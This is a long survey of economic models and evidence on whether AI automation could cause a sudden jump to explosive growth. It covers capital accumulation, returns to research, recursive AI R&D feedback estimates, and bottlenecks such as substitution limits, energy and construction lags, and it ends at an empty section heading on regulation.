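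Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, argues that much of the case for explosive future growth holds whether past growth accelerated continuously or came in separate eras. Continuous acceleration may resume, or a faster era may follow the present one, and Hanson's era-based projection is at least as dramatic as Roodman's. Karnofsky does think the case is somewhat weaker with eras, because there is no strong reason for successive eras to follow a pattern. Both readings undercut the idea that 3% is the natural rate of growth and that any departure from it needs extraordinary proof.

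For a *sudden* change, however, it matters a good deal which reading is right. If growth came in separate eras, it has jumped before, and the steady growth of recent decades is no evidence against another jump, since growth is steady in the middle of an era. But this reading doesn't identify a cause for another jump, and two past transitions with different causes don't show that a third is coming.

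The hyperbolic model offers a cause for accelerating growth and has a testable implication for AI: if machines could replace the extra people who used to produce extra ideas, the broken feedback loop might start working again. But the acceleration it describes is usually too slow to count as a growth jump. On a hyperbola, a tenfold increase in the growth rate takes 0.9 / (b ln 2) original doubling times. With Roodman's b of 0.55, that is 2.4 doubling times, or about 45 years from today's rate. The increase fits within one original doubling time only if b is above 1.3, which is higher than AI Impacts or Roodman found for world output or Kremer found for population.

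## How machines that replace workers could raise the growth rate

Higher output used to support more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Investment can still add machines, roads and buildings, but it cannot add workers. Advanced AI might restore the loop, because firms could build machines that do the work of people.

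The economic argument for faster growth rests on three claims: that machines could replace workers, that these machines would be quick to make and keep getting cheaper, and that they would speed up research. The first claim alone gives surprisingly little reason to expect a higher growth rate.

### When investment can buy workers

Economists often describe output with the formula

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

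where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is roughly capital's share of income, about a third. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

s·Y/K − δ

With a saving rate of 25%, depreciation of 5%, and capital worth three years of output (Y/K = 1/3), capital grows by 3.3% a year. If the workforce and technology stay fixed, this growth soon slows. By the time capital has doubled, output has risen by only 26%, because each new machine has fewer people to work with. Output per unit of capital has fallen to 0.21, so capital is growing by only about 0.25% a year. Today's economy avoids this slowdown because technology keeps improving.

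Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Labour becomes an accumulable input, one that people can increase by investing output. Doubling the machines now doubles output, and the formula shrinks to

Y = A·K, with growth = s·A − δ

A now stands for output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory that they revised in 2025, describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Growth no longer fades, but its speed depends entirely on s and A:

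| Saving rate | Growth if A is 1/3, roughly today's figure | Growth if A is 1 | Growth if A is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3% | 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 45% | 95% |

Automation alone doesn't produce a jump in growth. With today's saving rate and output per unit of capital, a fully automated economy would grow by about 3% a year, no faster than the present one. It could reach 45% a year by doubling its saving rate and making capital three times as productive.

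It does change the effect of technical progress, because steady progress gives steady growth in the ordinary economy but a rising growth rate in the automated one. At a saving rate of 25%, growth reaches 30% a year once A reaches 1.4. Starting from 1/3, A takes 72 years to reach that level if it improves by 2% a year, and 15 years if it improves by 10% a year.

### Saving, spending and two centuries of automation

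A standard rule implies that people would save heavily when returns are high. Under this rule, which Hanson used in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the return that savers require equals their impatience, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate of their consumption multiplied by a number that measures how much they dislike waiting for a richer future. Hanson set that number at 1. A higher value of 2 makes people more reluctant to postpone consumption. But if A is 1, investment earns 95% a year after depreciation, and even with a value of 2, savers would choose consumption growth of 46%, which requires saving about half their income. With a value of 4, they would save 28% and growth would be 23%.

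Income might also move to people who save less, such as retired owners of capital, or to people who save more. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as A keeps rising and people's reluctance to postpone consumption stays within some limit. The result would fail only if that reluctance grew without limit as people got richer, which seems unlikely.

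The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues, as another objection, that humans are still the final consumers, however good the AI workers are. If owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, as happened with China's empty housing developments. That is a real danger for an economy that builds the wrong things, but a weaker argument against fast growth in general. People who earn enormous returns can spend half and reinvest the rest, and in the calculation above consumption grows by 46% a year.

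History provides a more awkward objection. In a standard model that the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, long-run growth in output per worker is

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology. Extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output, and this multiplies the effect of each invention. Automation raises α, so it should raise growth. But machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and for most of that time neither growth nor capital's share of income rose much.

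One explanation is that partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever still needs labour, which lowers capital's share again. This offset disappears if machines can do the remaining tasks too. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which land and other natural resources are the only fixed inputs and earn 5% of income. Capital's share rises from 33% to 95%, so the multiplier 1/(1 − α) rises from 1.5 to 20. Technology improving by 1% a year would then produce annual growth of 20% instead of 1.5%.

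The historical objection is therefore strongest against AI that automates only some work. The most important dispute about bottlenecks is whether a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back everything else. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the capital share near the top of its range, and is only 5 at a capital share of 80%.

### Rising water and the plateau

In a 1998 article, Hanson doubted that any single technology would cause very fast growth. People fund the most promising projects first and continue until the last one only just pays the return savers require. A technology that makes some projects much more profitable doesn't change the return on that last project. Rival firms also start the profitable projects too early in order to be first, which uses up the extra gain. Even free electricity would do little at first, because most of what customers pay covers delivery.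 To raise growth a great deal, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment at once, and Hanson could think of none that did.

Machine labour is a plausible exception, as Hanson later argued in IEEE Spectrum. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, whereas manufacturing accounts for less than a tenth of American output. Cheap substitutes for human workers would affect nearly every business, while very advanced nanotechnology would make factories cheap but leave most of the economy unchanged.

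By September 1998 he had a model of this. He announced it in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), writing that steady growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more." Starting from 3% a year, that would mean 30% or more. When computers make up most of the workforce, the cost of a worker falls as fast as the cost of a computer.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple exogenous growth model, in which the modeller sets the pace of technological improvement and AI does not speed up research. Hanson describes its estimates as conservative. In the model, machines both help workers and replace them. At first computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise because the remaining work becomes more valuable. Once computers do most jobs, replacement can outweigh the help, and wages may fall as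 fast as computer prices.

Hanson uses the image of a landscape to explain why the change could be sudden. Each task is a point on the landscape, and the ground is higher where people have a greater advantage over machines. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are high on the slope. Machines do all the tasks that are under water, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or better. On an even slope, a steady rise floods about the same amount of land each year, which roughly matches the past two centuries of automation. But if the water reaches the edge of a wide plateau, the next small rise lets machines take over a vast range of jobs, even though the technology has improved no faster than before.

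Hanson thought growth would speed up for three reasons once machines could replace workers across a wide range of jobs. Factories can make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones, which by itself could double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of those machine workers would keep falling with the cost of computing. And a bigger, faster-growing market for computers would draw more people and money into improving them.

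He expected a plateau because he thought the first human-level machines would be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. An emulation would work like a person, so it would reach about human level at most tasks at the same time. The first might cost billions of dollars and the millionth perhaps a few thousand.

Today's AI systems instead learn from text, images and practice problems, and their abilities are very uneven. They beat most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, while robots are still clumsy in an ordinary kitchen. AI therefore seems likely to take over one kind of work after another, rather than nearly all at once as in the plateau argument. That argument still has some force within office work, where a system reliable enough to do one job might soon do many. It is weak for the economy as a whole unless robotics catches up at about the same time.

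### A robot that is only just worth buying

Trammell and Korinek describe a different threshold, which needs no breakthrough in AI. In one of their models, firms could build all-purpose robots from the start, but the robots cost too much compared with wages. As technology improves and capital accumulates, wages rise until a robot earns more than another ordinary machine would. If α is a third, this happens when capital per worker reaches half the price of a robot that can replace one worker. For a $1 million robot, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. As long as such robots can be built at some price, economic growth will eventually make them profitable.

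This makes a period of machine-driven growth look more likely at some point, but it doesn't make the change abrupt. Today's economy produces 1/3 of a unit of output a year per unit of capital, including everything workers contribute. Capital earns about a third of income, so an extra unit of capital with no extra workers adds only about 1/9 of a unit of output a year. When robots first become worth buying, they add no more than this. An economy made up entirely of such robots, with a saving rate of 25%, would add 2.8% to its capital each year through investment but lose 5% to wear, so it would shrink.

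Fast growth requires robots to become much cheaper. Output per unit of capital would have to rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, the value in the 45% case. In Trammell and Korinek's formula, it rises with the two-thirds power of the number of robots a dollar buys, so a dollar would have to buy 27 times as many. If a dollar bought 40% more robot labour every year, roughly the pace that Hanson gave in 2008 for computing power per dollar, this would take ten years. At 10% a year, it would take 35.

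Ten years is short enough to count as a growth jump as defined earlier, but 35 years is too long. How fast machine workers get cheaper therefore matters as much as when they first match people. Machines that do purely mental work could get cheaper very quickly, but the motors, gearboxes and batteries used for physical work have no record of getting cheaper at a comparable pace.

### Research that pays for more research

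Faster research would raise that pace. Economists usually model it with an equation for new ideas:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research effort, including researchers, computers and laboratories, and c is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as technology advances. Dividing by A gives technology's growth rate, c·R^λ·A^(−β). If β is positive and research effort stays fixed, that rate falls as A rises.

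Research effort therefore has to keep growing to keep progress steady. The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times technology eventually doubles each time research effort doubles. For the whole American economy, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu take a return of 0.32 from the same work, as the Foundation for American Innovation notes. The two figures are consistent, since effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3% a year, and 0.32 times 5.3% is 1.7%, close to the long-run growth rate of American income per person.

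The effect of automation on growth depends on production and research together. Suppose that doubling all the inputs that can be accumulated multiplies output by 2^a. If research effort also doubles, technology eventually improves by a factor of 2^r, where r is the return to research, and output rises by a factor of 2^(a+r). When a + r is above 1, each doubling of inputs more than doubles output. The extra output is more than enough to double the inputs again, so growth accelerates.

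Suppose r is 0.32. While labour is scarce, a is about a third, so a + r is about 0.65. If machines can do all the work and only natural resources earning 5% of income stay fixed, a is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. The sum reaches the dividing line of 1 when a is 0.68. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) uses a more detailed analysis and finds, similarly, that growth explodes once automation of production and research has passed a certain level.

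The Foundation for American Innovation regards this as an artifact of the model. In the simplest version, with no research, growth fades if a is slightly below 1 and rises without limit if a is slightly above it, and no real economy should depend on so small a difference. But when research is included and a is 0.95, the margin is fairly wide. The return to research could fall from 0.32 to 0.05 before acceleration stopped, so the model would still produce an explosion if Bloom's estimate were double the true value.

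The same critique is more convincing when it questions the 0.32 estimate. Economists estimated it for a world in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it would hold if effort rose a thousandfold. Ideas may also be too specialised for research in one industry to help another. A pizzeria that makes more pizza can spend more on improving pizza ovens, but once customers have had enough pizza they buy hamburgers, and the oven research doesn't help make those. The example applies less to AI, because better AI is useful for unusually many tasks, but that doesn't make the estimate any more reliable.

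### Fields that help each other

Research is divided among many fields, and progress in one often helps another. Better chips make it cheaper to test new AI software, and better software helps engineers design chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which a network of such fields accelerates as a whole.

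Their condition uses a table in which each entry gives the percentage by which progress in one field speeds up when technology in that field or another improves by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the fields together amplify an improvement, is above 1.

A made-up example with two fields shows why the links matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.6% and hardware progress by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.6% and software progress by 0.5%. Either field alone would slow down, since 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so the eigenvalue is 1.1 and the pair accelerates. A researcher who measured only software would wrongly conclude that no explosion was coming.

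Higher output also pays for more chips and research, which raise output again. In Davidson and colleagues' calibrated simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means the date at which the equations reach infinity, so the result shows how quickly the modelled feedback loops could strengthen. The six years begin only once software research is fully automated, which is the hard part. In the model, the result holds despite bottlenecks if machines take over further tasks fast enough.

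Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. In these models, robots that can build more robots raise the growth rate more than brilliant AI researchers who depend on human builders.

### Do harder ideas defeat the loop?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take more effort. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on farm research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept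 improving only because firms put in more people and money. He argues that anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating progress needs very strong evidence that AI will escape this pattern.

One reply is that AI could supply the extra effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, it would take a little over a year to be able to run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money. This comparison is somewhat too favorable, because part of the tenfold growth comes from rapidly rising investment, according to the paper, and part comes from the kind of research that is supposed to be getting harder.

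The semiconductor figures support a stronger reply. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, for a total of more than 21 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, a return to research of about 5, compared with 0.32 for the economy as a whole. Ideas did get harder to find, but chip capacity grew so much faster than the difficulty that chips could have more than kept up if they had been doing the research.

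But chips were not doing the research, and adding transistors does not necessarily produce more discoveries. Thorstad makes a related point about AI when he says that if someone claims machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, it is fair to ask what they mean by intelligence. He is also arguing against a stronger claim than faster economic growth, that self-improving AI will become vastly more intelligent than people. He says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, although he finds them highly contentious. His evidence rules out the argument that smart machines must produce runaway progress, but we still need to measure whether the return to research is high enough to produce it.

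A newer objection, which may be harder to answer, is that adding researchers speeds up research only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time. Nine teams cannot run nine experiments at once if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are already. Trammell, in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible.

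According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a single leading developer's computers could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI able to do their work cost about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands, so this would be an increase of about ten doublings, far outside the range from which economists have estimated returns to research. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for this is weaker than it appeared.

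A thousandfold increase in researchers also gives only a one-time boost to growth unless the number keeps rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats improvements that make AI cheaper to run as population growth for artificial researchers. If AI becomes more capable but no cheaper, its population stays fixed and cannot sustain exponential growth when new ideas keep getting harder to find. This is Kremer's argument about population and ideas, except that computing power, rather than food, limits the population.

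### The loop as measured in 2026

AI companies now use their own systems to develop the next ones, so researchers can begin to measure this feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding people and chips. To find out, they multiply three numbers and check whether the result is above 1.

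The first is the return to research on AI software. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, has tripled each year. Research staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1, three times the figure for the American economy.

The second is the effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double the productivity of AI research, a gain of 15% per point.

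The third number, the actual gain in productivity per point, is the hardest to find. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, gaining 4.5 points raises research productivity by about half. The three numbers multiply to 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself but not trivial. If an outside improvement doubled efficiency once, the loop would add another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.6 of that, and so on, for a total of about two and a half doublings.

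Two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), and small changes to it can change the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate for the whole process of building a model suggests, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which puts the measured 9% above it. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, as another estimate suggests for the largest models, the threshold is 18%. Research inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work grew 100-fold in six months, which could mean that research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year and that the return to it is lower.

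The reports behind the 9% are no more reliable. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic has published a figure of about 4 times for its own staff. Nobody has checked these numbers in a controlled experiment with recent models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rapid change from people writing code by hand in 2021 to chatbots supplying short snippets, and then to agents writing entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite a roughly eightfold rise in the amount of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But code is only one input to research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers also have to handle vague goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a change has improved a model.

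A more direct test is to have AI try to make the improvements itself. Over several years, volunteers have made the training of a small language model 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work and costs $2,500, though it regards the estimate as very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from a recent record and with up to $10,000 to spend. The models made only small contributions, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about four percentage points at the estimated rate.

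Starting from a heavily optimised record is a hard test because the easy gains are gone, but the loop faces the same difficulty. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If agents mostly find easy improvements, their arrival brings a burst of progress that fades as those improvements run out, unless better agents can find harder ones.

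Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training becomes only twice as efficient and then stops improving until AI can speed up the other. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. By their account, AI research has not yet reached that stage, though the most uncertain of the three numbers is moving in that direction.

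Even a self-sustaining loop might stay inside AI research for some time. A system can get much better at optimising software, where a computer can check the result in minutes, without getting much better at nursing or running a building site. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

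## Bottlenecks that could prevent the jump or make it gradual

If AI did a hospital's paperwork, scheduling and diagnosis for free, the hospital could still admit only as many patients as its nurses could wash, lift and feed. Nursing would be a bottleneck, a task or resource that limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly doubt it because of bottlenecks, which those who expect explosive growth mostly think will limit it only slightly or temporarily.

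### Ceilings, speed limits and slow transitions

A bottleneck can limit how large output gets, limit how fast it grows, or merely spread the change over more years. People often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for another.

A ceiling on world output doesn't by itself rule out explosive growth. If output could never exceed ten times its present level, the economy would reach that ceiling in 78 years at 3% annual growth and in just under nine years at 30%. A speed limit can prevent explosive growth without capping output. If builders can add at most 10% a year to the world's factories, output may eventually become a thousand times larger without growth ever being explosive. Even without a ceiling or speed limit, slow adoption can make growth gradual. If firms take sixty years to adopt machines that raise output tenfold, the gain adds only about 4% a year.

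### When nine-tenths of the work becomes free

A simple example is an economy of 100 equally paid workers in which every product needs the same fixed mix of tasks. AI takes over the tasks of 90 workers and does them for free. The other ten do tasks that AI can't do and that nobody gets better at. If the 90 can't learn those tasks, output doesn't rise at all. If they all retrain, ten times as many people do the remaining tasks and output rises tenfold, but it can't rise further however good the AI becomes.

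The answer changes if people can partly substitute one thing for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Fixed proportions mean σ = 0. If σ is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever gets cheaper. Let f be the share of costs that AI cannot touch. When everything else becomes free, output is multiplied by

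(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)) if the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, and

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) if they don't.

With f at 10%, the results are:

| σ | Freed workers don't move | Freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Much of the dispute about bottlenecks is over which cell of this table applies. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the review by Erdil and Besiroglu, lets resources move freely and cites estimates of σ between capital and labour of 0.45 to 0.87. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set σ at 0.3 and, in their simplest illustrations, leave the rest of the economy unchanged. Software is about 2% of American output today, and they find that making it free and unlimited would raise output by less than 1%. Doing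 the same for cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by just under a fifth. If the freed office workers could be equally useful elsewhere, that gain would be nearly 80% under the first formula.

The estimates of σ are based on how firms have chosen between workers and the machines available so far. The value of σ between the tasks AI automates and the tasks it doesn't could be quite different.

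### Whether the last tasks ever run out

The remaining share need not stay at 10%. With fixed proportions and workers who move, the ceiling doubles to twentyfold when the share falls to 5%, and reaches a hundredfold at 1%. While automation continues, growth therefore depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks:

growth from automation = (yearly rate at which f shrinks) / (1 − σ)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones use this result to explain how two centuries of automation could leave growth steady. If firms automate a constant fraction of the *remaining* tasks each year, the share left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In their simulation, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income while doing a vanishing share of the tasks. This happens because spending shifts towards whatever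 still needs labour, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease, so the economy's growth depends on the sectors that improve slowly.

Explosive growth along such a path would require very fast automation. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires the share of tasks not yet automated to shrink by about 18% a year, halving roughly every four years.

Suppose instead that firms automate a constant fraction of the *original* tasks, 2.5% of them every year for forty years, again with fixed proportions and workers who retrain. Output takes 20 years to double, an average growth rate of 3.5% a year. By year 36 it is ten times its starting level, by year 38 twenty times, and by year 39 forty times. In practice, a shortage of machines would slow growth in the last few years. But the example shows that bottlenecks can hold growth down for decades before it jumps suddenly. Erdil and Besiroglu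 likewise argue that when tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones adds the most value.

So bottlenecks make the change gradual if each remaining task is harder to automate than the one before. If the last tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones, bottlenecks make the change later and more sudden.

Research has bottlenecks too. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Aghion, Jones and Jones find that if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is below 1 and people must do some of them, a one-off increase in automation produces more ideas for a while but no lasting rise in growth, as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If σ is 1, automating a large enough fraction of tasks is enough for explosive growth. Jones adds that weak links may delay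 AI's benefits and make its dangers arrive sooner, since breaking one link can disable a whole chain.

### Nordhaus's search for early signs

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether American data showed the first signs of an explosion, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. His model has one rapidly improving input, information capital, and one that hardly grows, labour. If σ between them is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. With σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth goes off his chart after about 70 years. He looked for six signs:

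| Sign | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | No |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital growing faster than output | Ratio slowly falling since 1960 | No |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though computers' own share recently fell | Yes |
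| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | None across a broad range of industries | No |

In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital implies a wait of more than a century.

These tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about the rest of this century, because they extend trends from a period when machines could not do most human work. The model treats σ as a constant, but AI that could do a plumber's job would change how easily capital replaces labour. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none removes the limit altogether. We could not predict that change from data on cockpits with one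 or two pilots.

### Seventy years of weak links

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast the share of tasks left to people has shrunk. They used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far each one had been automated in different years. For private business as a whole, they put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the remaining share shrank by about 1.7% a year. At their σ, explosive growth would require it to shrink about ten times as fast.

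They estimate that machines have been getting better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. They call the measurement "heroic", and the 3.6 points could be as little as 0.1 if ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true pace.

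They then simulate the future in two ways. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if people must always do 3% of tasks, income never becomes infinite, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

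Even the faster simulation takes longer than the 15 to 25 years in the definition of a growth jump, although most of the acceleration comes after 2040. Weak links account for much of the delay. A one-equation version without them, with the same initial growth and feedback strength, reaches infinity in 23 years instead of about 40.

The projections are also sensitive to assumptions, and the paper is still a draft. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a post from early March, quotes it as predicting output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable after 2100. The late-March draft projects growth near 10% by 2040 in its faster case. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply from July, quotes 13% but expects at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. The reply disagrees with Jones more about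 the pace of automation than about the economics.

### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give a range of odds that each of nine objections would block explosive growth once AI can do most human work. The middle column below lists each objection's main effect.

| Objection | Main effect | Odds of blocking explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Delay, or a ceiling if some jobs stay closed to it | 10–33% |
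| Land, energy or capital runs short | Ceiling for land and energy, speed limit for capital | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | Slow transition | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | Ceiling while people must check it | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Hides growth without preventing it | 10–33% |
| Research gets too hard | Speed limit | 1–10% |
| People prefer human-made things | Ceiling | 1–10% |
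| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | A general reason for doubt | 1–10% |
| Physics limits output | Ceiling | 1–10% |

If the nine bottlenecks were independent, the chance that none of them is decisive would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the bottlenecks are strongly related. If very capable AI can find ways around one, it can probably find ways around others, which makes it more likely that none of the nine is decisive. They put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even.

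Their odds concern explosive growth at any time this century, whether or not it arrives suddenly.

### Energy, land and materials

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the earth receives about a thousand times as much power from the sun as people use, and that towns and buildings cover about 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If people never used energy or land more efficiently, land would run out first, after a 67-fold rise in output. That would take 16 years at 30% growth a year, so these limits leave enough room for a period of explosive growth.

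Better technology can also loosen resource limits. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a given computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, an early electronic computer that used about 150 kilowatts. Computing is the most favourable case, though. Making steel from ore takes a minimum amount of energy that no design can avoid. Minerals and clean water could also run short locally well before land or sunlight did.

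A resource that no one has foreseen might limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to estimate the chance of this. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slowing population growth, has appeared in that time. From this record, a standard rule for estimating chances from few cases gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They think the true chance is well below 40%, because today's known inputs leave a lot of room for faster growth.

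### Building factories, power stations and robots

Sunlight is useless without panels and power lines, so in practice the speed of construction matters more than the total supply of energy. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by letting actual investment follow intended investment with a lag. If the economy would grow at rate G without the lag, and the average lag is D years, then growth g satisfies

g × (1 + gD) = G

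An economy that would otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year grows at 41% if the average lag is six months, 31% if it is two years and 23% if it is five. In today's economy, a two-year lag reduces growth only from 3% to 2.8%. They describe the effect of delays as minor, which is right for lags of a few months but not for the several years it can take to build a power station or chip factory.

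They also point out that explosive growth would be only twice China's peak rate of about 15%. But China was catching up with richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. A better reply is that AI and robots would do the building, so construction would speed up as their numbers grew. Construction would then be a tight limit at first but loosen over time.

The number of AI workers also depends on how much computing hardware has been built. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human workforce of billions. Even if perfect software had appeared that year, a jump in output would have required building more chips first.

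### Experiments that can't be hurried

Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, four for laboratory work and six for trials on patients. AI that did the laboratory work instantly would still leave six years of trials. Testing how well crops, building materials and batteries last requires similar waits.

Long trials delay results but don't limit how many trials can run at once. After six years, a company that starts a hundred six-year trials every year will also be finishing a hundred every year. The delay matters more when experiments have to run in sequence. Simulation could replace some trials, but only where scientists already understand the process well enough to trust the simulation.

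Growth could also speed up for a time without new discoveries. Erdil and Besiroglu note that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times using existing technology. They therefore think it very unlikely that the difficulty of research alone would block explosive growth. In a model with no technical progress, they find that saving 20% of output is enough for 30% growth if the hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000, which is their estimate for the computing hardware.

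That estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies. They estimate that a spot-welding robot costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the same formula would require saving more than 80% of output. Many jobs need no robot, and robots should get cheaper with mass production. Even so, the cost of physical work looks like a tighter limit than the pace of science.

### Regulation and unreliable AI

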